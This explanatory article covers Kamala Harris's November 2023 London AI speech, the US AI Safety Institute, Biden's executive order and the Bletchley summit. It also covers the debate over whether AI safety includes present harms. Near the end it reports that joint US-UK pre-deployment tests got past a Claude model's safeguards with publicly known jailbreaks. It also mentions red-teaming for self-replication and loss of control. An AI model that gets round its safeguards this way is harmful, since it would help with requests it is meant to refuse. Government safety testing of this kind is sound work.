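# Kamala Harris's November 2023 London speech on AI and the US AI Safety Institute

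## The speech, its setting and what it announced

On 1 November 2023 Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, gave a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) at the US Embassy in London. She announced a new government body, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and argued that "AI safety" should cover harms people already suffer as well as threats to humanity as a whole. The institute still exists, but it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

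Harris was in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, Britain's Second World War codebreaking centre, about 50 miles from London. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part. They mainly discussed frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They considered misuse, loss of human control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

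On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement of shared concern. The signatories acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models (quoted in the UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, 2023), as well as risks such as bias and loss of privacy. On the second day, participants backed a report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the state of the science. Several governments and the leading companies also agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release, a practice known as pre-deployment testing.

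The American institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Commerce Department. NIST has no general power to regulate AI companies. It publishes technical guidance, such as its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary for companies unless a law, regulator or contract makes it binding.

### Why Harris spoke for the White House

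Harris had led much of the administration's public work on AI since the spring. On 4 May 2023 she and other officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Joe Biden dropped in. According to the White House (2023) readout, they discussed openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate them and their security against attack. In her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) connected the subject with her work as attorney general of California to protect older people from online scammers. In July she met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), she rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protection, a phrase she used again in London.

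The White House traced its voluntary company commitments to the May meeting. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, and eight more companies followed in September, which made the 15 that the White House cited at the time of the speech. There were eight promises, which the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) sets out:

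- test systems before release, partly through independent experts
- share information about risks with governments, researchers and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- develop ways to show users that content is AI-generated
- publish systems' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses
- give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination
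- use advanced AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The administration attached no penalties to the commitments and created no mechanism to monitor compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024, on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. For model weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

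These scores measure public evidence of compliance rather than compliance itself. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero, and there are decent security reasons not to disclose it. The low figure is therefore better evidence that the public could not check this promise than that companies broke it. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments when Biden's executive order on AI was revoked, so they outlasted his administration, at least formally.

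### The week of the summit

Sunak (2023) gave the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* at the Royal Society in London on Thursday 26 October. He announced that Britain would establish "the world’s first AI Safety Institute" to examine and test new models, and said that his government would not rush to regulate. The institute (UK AISI) was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Also on 26 October, the White House announced that Harris would travel to Britain, deliver a "major policy speech" in London and represent the United States at the summit.

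On Monday 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". He and Harris presented it together that day.

The summit opened at Bletchley Park on Wednesday 1 November, while Harris was in London. She spoke at the embassy from 1:43 to 1:59 p.m. to about 250 people, including the former prime minister Theresa May, according to Nadia Bilbassy-Charters's (2023) *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. Early that evening Harris met Sunak at 10 Downing Street, where he called the speech "incredibly significant".

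Harris reached Bletchley Park at 11:54 a.m. on Thursday 2 November, the last of the leaders to arrive. She was scheduled for two sessions, one with foreign leaders and one that also included company executives and civil society representatives. This account comes from another pool reporter, Erica Green (2023), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*. Harris told the press afterwards that her message about the "full spectrum" of AI risk had been well received.

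### The speech from beginning to end

Harris began with the benefits of AI, naming new medicines, higher farm output and help against climate change, according to the White House transcript. She then turned to its dangers, starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons. These are often classed as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. She agreed that these threats demand global action, but added present harms such as wrongful imprisonment and disinformation, and defined AI safety to include both.

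Harris spoke briefly about her mother, a scientist who had wanted to end breast cancer, and then described a future in which AI is "used to advance the public interest". She went on to list what the administration had done so far. She mentioned the AI Bill of Rights, a White House blueprint of principles, and named three results to expect from Biden's new executive order: a program for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals, tools to identify AI-generated content, and a requirement that developers send safety test results to the government.

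Harris then covered the institute in a single sentence, saying it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use." She next turned to the rules for the government's own use of AI and said she hoped American domestic policy would serve as a model for the world. On international norms, she reported that 30 countries had joined an American declaration on military AI. She then cited an initial $200 million from ten foundations.

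Harris was sharper about companies, describing their voluntary commitments as a "minimum" baseline and an initial step. She argued that history shows that, without regulation and strong oversight, "some technology companies choose to prioritize profit" over customers, communities and democracy. She called for Congress to pass laws that would make AI safer without stifling innovation, and pointed out that privacy and consumer protection laws already applied to AI companies. Near the end she rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation, saying that both were possible and necessary.

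The duty to hand over test results was the closest thing in the speech to regulation of AI developers, and it rested entirely on the executive order.

### What the executive order required

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defense. He directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly speaking large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security. Under the order as printed in the Federal Register (2023), a developer had to tell the government about:

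- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training process against attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm, and the measures the company had taken in response

NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until the guidelines existed, developers had to report any red-teaming results they had on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

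The order provisionally applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. Harris told the embassy audience that "AI developers" would have to submit their results, which was much broader than the order because most developers fell below the threshold. Those above it had to inform the government but did not need its permission to release a model.

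President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as item (ggg) among 78 Biden-era actions. The revocation did not by itself cancel the actions agencies had already taken under the order, as Brookings explains in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which directs officials to review all of those agency actions.

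In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which expands voluntary government oversight of frontier models but does not introduce licensing. Some of its tasks resemble those Biden set in the old order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The fact sheet and what became of its measures

The White House published a fact sheet to accompany the speech. It contains seven measures:

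- the US AI Safety Institute
- draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI
- new endorsements of the declaration on military AI
- a funding initiative by ten foundations
- a virtual hackathon to build tools that detect and block robocalls, especially those using AI-generated voices
- a call for international standards to authenticate government content and identify AI-generated content
- a plan to draft a pledge on responsible government use of AI with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries

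Harris left the last three out of her speech. At that point, one was a planned event, another an appeal and the third an intention, while the draft rules were ready for comment.

Those rules came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. They would require agencies to assess the effects of AI systems that bear on people's rights or safety, monitor the risks and give people a way to appeal against harm. The comment period ended on 5 December 2023, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Harris announced the final policy on 28 March 2024. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put safeguards in place, and had to stop using any system that lacked them unless agency leaders justified an exception. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* gives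 the example of airport travelers, who could refuse facial recognition without losing their place in line.

The Trump administration replaced this policy, which Harris had announced in the speech, on 3 April 2025 but kept much of its substance. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies to cut bureaucratic restrictions and favor American products. Agencies must still keep a Chief AI Officer, publish yearly inventories of their AI uses and apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact AI". They must stop using any such system if they cannot properly reduce its risks. Brookings judges the new guidance similar to the old.

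The military declaration dates from February 2023, when the United States set out norms for armed forces' use of AI and autonomous systems, including compliance with international humanitarian law, proper training of personnel, rigorous testing and legal review. It is a political statement, not a treaty. Harris said in the speech that 30 countries had joined, while the fact sheet lists 31. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* gives 32, which matches the fact sheet's list if the United States is added.

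Support grew quickly at first, reaching 47 states by 22 November 2023, as Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join this one, as the journalist Amber Wang noted in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*.

American enthusiasm for such statements later cooled. A separate series of summits on military AI held its third meeting in Spain in February 2026. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that both countries declined to sign the summit's declaration. Forty states had endorsed it when RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, published its commentary later that month, compared with more than 60 for its 2024 predecessor. The refusal suggests that Washington had lost interest in leading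 on the subject, though it did not withdraw the United States from its own 2023 declaration.

Ten foundations, including the Ford, MacArthur and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, committed more than $200 million to work on democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, accountability and international rules. They also formed a network to coordinate "new philanthropic giving", but that wording doesn't make clear whether the $200 million was itself new or included grants they had already planned. The fact sheet contains no breakdown by foundation, no timetable and no arrangement for reporting spending, so outsiders have little to check the pledge against.

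## The argument that AI safety includes present harms

Only a short passage of the speech deals with what "AI safety" should mean. In the White House transcript, the argument has four steps:

1. AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons are "profound" threats to humanity.
2. Other threats are already causing harm, and to many people they "also feel existential".
3. Harris gives four examples: an older man who loses his healthcare plan through a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI), a young father wrongfully imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and a flood of disinformation that leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction.
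4. A definition of AI safety must therefore cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", which includes threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole.

After each example, Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for the person, the family or, in the case of disinformation, democracy. She did not claim that any of these harms was as bad as human extinction. Stickings reports in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'* that a White House official listed "core questions" behind the speech, such as whose interests AI serves and who suffers its harms most acutely. A definition of AI safety that covers only threats to humanity as a whole leaves out these questions.

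### Pressure for a broader definition

Two days earlier, on 30 October 2023, more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners had made a similar case in an open letter to Sunak, calling his summit "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, a British campaign group, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, according to Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

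The signatories objected to a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, while the companies building frontier systems sought to shape the rules. They pointed to algorithms that fire workers or profile loan applicants by postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and big technology companies that squeeze out artists and small businesses. They wanted the communities most exposed to such harms to have an equal say.

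Harris reached much the same conclusion, but she called the largest threats profound, while the signatories considered them speculative. None of her four examples concerned jobs or the market power of AI companies.

On 31 October, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Sara Jacobs and 21 other members of Congress also asked Harris to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit, in their *Letter to Vice President Harris on AI* (2023). They cited Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's article in *Science*, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" Their letter came only a day before the speech, so it is better evidence of what her allies wanted than of what shaped her text.

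### The record behind the four examples

Harris named no real cases. In the best-known one about healthcare, patients and the families of dead patients sued UnitedHealth on 14 November 2023, after she had spoken. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the federal health insurance for older Americans. The *Lokken* amended complaint (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict, a tool that projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, to end or deny coverage for that care. It does not allege that the tool removed anyone from a plan, which was the harm in Harris's example.

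InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers wanted rehabilitation stays kept within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. UnitedHealth has said the tool is only a guide. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and of good faith continue, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, as Becker's Payer Issues reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs' August filing in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026) shows the two sides still arguing over which defenses the insurer may raise, so the claim that the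 algorithm wrongly deprived patients of care remains an allegation.

Since the speech, the United States has passed the Take It Down Act of 2025, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people online without their consent, including AI forgeries. In April 2026 James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to crimes that included harassing at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images. The federal attorney's office believes he is the first person convicted under the act (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). The case closely resembles Harris's example of an abusive partner.

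Strahler later received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene material depicting children, so his sentence is a poor guide to the likely punishment for a deepfake of an adult alone. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that such cases are getting harder to prosecute.

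The evidence on facial recognition was already strong in 2023. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. Nine of the arrests took place before the speech. Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Robert Williams, one of the 14, against the Detroit police. The settlement in his case bars Detroit officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has passed a similar rule, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions ban police use of the technology. Another man on the list sued in June 2026, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

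It is less clear how far "biased" software is to blame. Yu and Wessler point to studies that found more false matches for people of color, women, the young and the old. Most of the known victims are Black. But the cases also involve police mistakes. Kimberlee Williams, a white woman from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited, and detectives never checked whether she could have been there. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts fewer wrongful arrests, at least nine by March 2026, and calls such errors "as much human as machine".

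Harris's claim about disinformation is the broadest of the four and the least supported. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2023), advocacy groups that wrote to thank her cited deepfake videos aimed at voters in Slovakia and a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the British opposition. These examples show that people were using AI to deceive voters, but not that the fakes changed many votes, let alone that the public could no longer tell fact from fiction. The groups themselves called the Starmer recording "discredited", so at least some people could evidently tell it was fake.

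### Whether the conclusion needs the word "existential"

Harris used "existential" for a threat to humanity's survival when she talked about bioweapons, and for the ruin of one life when she talked about the man and his healthcare plan. If someone argued that AI safety covers harms like his because it deals with existential threats and these harms are existential, the argument would fail, because the word has a different meaning in each premise.

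Her conclusion still holds without the word "existential." In aviation or medicine, safety means preventing serious harm from a technology, whether it affects one person or thousands. If AI systems help put innocent people in jail, that is a safety problem in the ordinary sense.

The simpler argument puts wrongful arrests and engineered pandemics under one heading but gives no guidance on how to divide money or staff between them. Calling both "existential" suggests that they deserve similar weight, but Harris offered no argument for that.

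Present harms may also connect to existential risk more literally. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems may magnify other existential risks. This is plausible for disinformation, since a society that cannot agree on facts will probably handle a catastrophe badly, but not for one man's wrongful arrest. The argument covers present harms only so far as they worsen existential risk, which would leave out much of what Harris wanted to include.

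### The case for a broad meaning and the case for a narrow one

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give three reasons against tying AI safety to existential risk. Doing so may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe. They want an "epistemically inclusive and pluralistic conception of AI safety", though they stress that existential risk remains an important subject. In their letter to Sunak, the civil society groups made the practical argument that dealing with today's harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

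Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also looked at what safety researchers actually study. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI that mention safety, robustness or alignment, and followed references from 11 influential papers. From 2,783 results they kept 383. The search closed, by coincidence, on the day Harris spoke. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk:

- noise and outliers in data, the largest group
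- lack of monitoring
- system misspecification, such as getting the requirements wrong
- lack of control enforcement, including AI agents whose goals don't match human preferences
- unsafe exploration, when a system takes dangerous actions while learning
- adversarial attacks
- conditions that change after training
- undesirable behavior, the smallest group, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk

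The review is good evidence that AI safety research was never only about extinction. It supports Harris's argument less than its title suggests, because most of the research it covers concerns the reliability of software, not benefit denials or fake sexual images. This is partly because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers tied to one narrow field of application, which would rule out many studies of insurance or policing. They also left out most preprints and the online forums where much discussion of existential risk takes place, so their count understates that work too.

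One way to keep a narrow meaning is to give the largest risks their own name. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "existential safety" and acknowledges neglecting "many non-existential safety and social issues". A separate term lets specialists focus on the largest risks without denying that other work is also safety work. The two kinds of work can still overlap, since many principles of existential safety have "concrete, present-day analogues in safety and ethics".

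British officials argued that the summit could concentrate on frontier models and leave other issues to other forums. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, they pointed out that bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were already holding talks on AI, and that those talks mainly covered other issues or left out much of the world.

Different problems also call for different skills. Neither nH Predict nor a police face-matching tool is a frontier model, and the harm depends heavily on how insurers and officers use them. Testing whether a chatbot can help with bioweapons would not reveal a detective's careless use of a face match. People who can do that chatbot testing are scarce. *On the UK Summit* quotes Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, as saying that his hardest challenge was "persuading leading AI researchers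 to join the government". When he arrived in June 2023, the department employed one full-time frontier researcher.

Hogarth's team also considered present harms. At Bletchley Park it ran sessions on risks to society as well as on catastrophic risks, and Hogarth said, "We care about both." The scarcity of testers is a good reason to give them a narrow job, but a weaker reason to narrow the meaning of AI safety, because a government can hire people with other training to examine AI in benefit systems and policing.

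### How people received the speech

On 10 November, advocacy groups including Public Citizen, Access Now and the two largest American teachers' unions commended Harris for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms". Her contested use of "existential" also got attention. The *New York Times* headline was "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", according to the White House's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*.

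Some of the hostility had little to do with Harris's argument. *The Spectator*, a British conservative magazine, published Gray's *Kamala Harris's brain-dead AI plan* before she spoke. In the same magazine, Colwell's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* addressed her examples. He wrote that people already lose health coverage by mistake, spread disinformation and imprison the innocent without AI, and that AI is supposed to compensate for human error. He accepted that Harris had often done civil rights work well, but argued that "not everything is about civil rights" and that the technology might kill everyone.

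Colwell is right that these harms are older than AI, and the facial recognition cases show how much human error contributes. But a machine can make an old harm worse by making it easier to inflict or by giving it an air of authority. His examples of human failure don't show whether AI adds to the harm, which is the important question.

Castro, in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US*, criticized Harris from the opposite side. Sunak had acknowledged that some experts thought existential threats would never materialize, and Castro objected that Harris had warned of them with "no such caveats." His objection has some merit, since she presented the danger as beyond question, but he did not mention that she immediately went on to argue for attention to other harms.

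Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official for the summit, told reporters, "I think the short-term risks, long-term risks distinction is overblown," according to a *Politico* article reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024). He argued that companies were already training far more powerful models, so the dangers from those models were near-term too.

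### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns

Many who favored the broad definition feared that talk of extinction would distract from harms already happening. *Nature* had told readers in an editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and disputes it. Harris did not claim in the speech that talk of extinction was a distraction, and her definition doesn't depend on that claim.

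In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI's existential risks distract the public from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated outcomes of these kinds on measures such as AI's ability to cause them, their likelihood and their impact.

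Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Only the second experiment showed a sign of distraction, with participants rating the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051), and the larger third experiment showed no such drop. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

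In a newer study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that talk of jobs, relationships and mental health raises concern more than talk of extinction does. They work for organizations with an interest in mobilizing the public, and they asked which message works best, not whether one weakens another.

Neither study covers the people who allocate money and staff, and reading five headlines is a poor substitute for years of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point: Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A link between talk of extinction and those effects would be hard to prove. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential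 Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk fuels hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms, but offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT prompted the investment, which then prompted the fears.

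## How the speech set the United States apart from Britain

Sunak set out the British approach at the Royal Society six days before Harris spoke. The two differed on which risks to put first, who should lead and how soon to legislate.

### Risks, leadership and laws

Sunak warned mainly that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build and that, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but he also told people not to lose sleep over it.

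Harris spent much more of her speech on present harms than Sunak did, though he promised that his institute would also study "social harms like bias and misinformation". They differed more sharply on loss of control, which Harris did not mention. Her two examples of threats to humanity, cyberattacks and bioweapons, both involve people misusing AI. Her government did raise the danger that day at Bletchley Park, where Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the most advanced systems "may not operate as we intend", according to the prepared text of *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

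Both governments claimed to lead. Sunak said Britain was "doing far more than other countries" to keep people safe, and pointed to its privileged access to AI companies' models. Harris's aides told *Politico* that she wanted every country, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint, according to the article reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024). The American industry was far stronger. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that the British AI sector attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American figure.

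The United States and Britain disagreed most clearly about legislation. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don’t yet fully understand", and his AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said the government planned no AI bill for the next session of Parliament. Harris wanted Congress to act "swiftly", though she named no bill. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the European Union's AI law through its parliament, thought it made no sense to warn of a substantial risk and then "do nothing about it", as ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reported.

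Sunak replied that a government must be able to test models before it can regulate them. That is a reasonable argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against making companies disclose their test results, as Biden had just ordered, since disclosure is one way for a government to learn what it doesn't yet understand.

### The charge that Washington upstaged the summit

Before Harris spoke, some in Sunak's Conservative Party questioned the timing of her speech and suggested that Washington was trying to overshadow the summit, Andrew MacAskill reported for Reuters. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, later told Bloomberg that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead.

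Several events that week support the charge:

- Biden signed his executive order two days before the summit opened.
- Harris gave her speech in London on the opening day, to more people than took part in the whole summit.
- She and Raimondo announced the US institute six days after Sunak had promised the world's first, and a day before Britain formally launched its own.
- A White House official told reporters in a background note that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI".

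Bilbassy-Charters names nobody who left the Bletchley Park summit for the embassy event, though it could have drawn guests away. The White House streamed the speech live, and a press pool attended. Only Harris's meeting with embassy staff afterwards was closed to reporters.

Raimondo announced the institute at the summit, which makes it harder to argue that Washington was ignoring Sunak's event. But ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* described her announcement, coming so soon after the executive order, as "far from an internationalist move".

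### The replies and the question of motive

Asked on a *Politico* podcast whether Washington had stolen his thunder, Sunak said, "I think actually the opposite," and that he was pleased the Americans had chosen that moment for the speech and the order. At his closing press conference he called the American institute "a very welcome development". A Downing Street source told reporters "It's all part of it", according to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI*.

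As hosts, British officials had obvious reasons to be polite about an ally, so these statements are weak evidence of what they thought in private. One British official was more specific, telling Bloomberg that Washington had informed London of its plans for an institute months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. If so, the Americans did not simply copy Sunak's announcement of 26 October. An American official also said that the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements.

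Speaking to reporters at Bletchley Park on 2 November, Harris credited Sunak with "great leadership" in bringing the participants together. She also described American policy, "potentially immodestly", as a model for other nations. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told ITPro Today that her office had helped to get civil society leaders invited.

There is good evidence that the White House wanted to lead on AI and be seen to lead. On 26 October, it said in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) that the trip would advance its "global leadership" on AI. Officials told *Politico* that Harris had pushed to bring a finished executive order and other announcements with her. Bloomberg reported that she spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, but it named no source for that motive.

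The idea that US officials also meant to diminish Sunak is an inference. None of them said so, and the months of notice they gave London make it less likely. They may well have wanted both a successful British summit and most of the credit for AI policy.

### How observers judged the summit

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak had achieved his aims, "albeit narrow ones". He considered the agreement on testing models, the permanent British institute, the scientific report and the promise of further summits to be near the upper end of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. But he also wrote that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of global leadership, and that British influence in AI might already have peaked.

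The United States had more AI policy to present than Britain, which had more success at bringing governments together. Cuéllar (2023), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, credited British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough". In Nover's *Did the US steal the UK’s AI thunder?*, Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group praised Downing Street for "a great event" but called Biden's order the most detailed set of AI policies any American administration had produced.

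### The two institutes at birth

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government had announced in April 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes its funding, team and powers. The American institute began with much less, according to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, published in a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group.

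| | UK AISI | US AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million initially invested in the taskforce, with annual funding at the 2024–25 level promised for the rest of the decade if still needed | No money appropriated by Congress |
| Staff | The taskforce's research team | NIST as a whole had about 20 employees working on emerging technologies |
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
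| Access to models | Leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access, and the government sought the same for the institute | No access agreements, but developers of the largest models had to report safety test results to the government |

Neither the American nor the British institute was a regulator. The British institute's founding paper ruled out declaring any system "safe" or taking responsibility for release decisions. By early 2024 the British institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing, according to its third progress report. The institute wanted 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year.

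Britain had the stronger testing team but depended on companies' goodwill. The United States could require information from the largest developers, most of which were American, but had not yet built a team that could check what they reported. Each government therefore had a practical reason to cooperate with the other.

The founding paper is also evidence that Britain cared about more than extinction. It defines AI safety as preventing and reducing harms to "individuals, groups, organisations, nations or globally", which is close to Harris's "full spectrum". Its plans for early evaluations included biased outputs, privacy harms and discrimination as well as weapons and loss of control.

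### What followed the speech

If the two governments had been serious rivals in AI safety, their cooperation should have suffered. It went fairly well for the next year.

The Bletchley Declaration, which the two countries endorsed on the day of the speech, included both sets of priorities. Its signatories called fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important", and named housing, employment and justice among the areas where AI already poses risks. With frontier models, they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They also accepted that countries might regulate differently, so neither Sunak nor Harris had to change position on legislation.

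Britain had wanted the emphasis on cybersecurity and biotechnology from the start, and it was already in a draft that Bloomberg had seen by 19 October (Fortune, 2023). Negotiators had to settle the text before the summit opened, so Harris's speech can hardly have shaped it. American diplomats may, however, have argued for the broader passages beforehand.

At Bletchley Park, Raimondo also committed the United States to a formal partnership between the institutes. *Politico* had doubts about how it would work, given Washington's nervousness about national security and the concentration of leading AI companies in the United States. Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Raimondo called it "the culmination of that commitment" in *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*. The two governments planned at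 least one joint test of a publicly accessible model and said they would explore staff exchanges.

The institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested two American models before release. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and whether its safeguards held. In most cases they got past the safeguards they tested with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

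The second was OpenAI's o1, which they tested in the same three areas of ability. It solved 45% of the 40 public cybersecurity challenges the American team used, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. It did about as well as the best earlier model on software and AI development.

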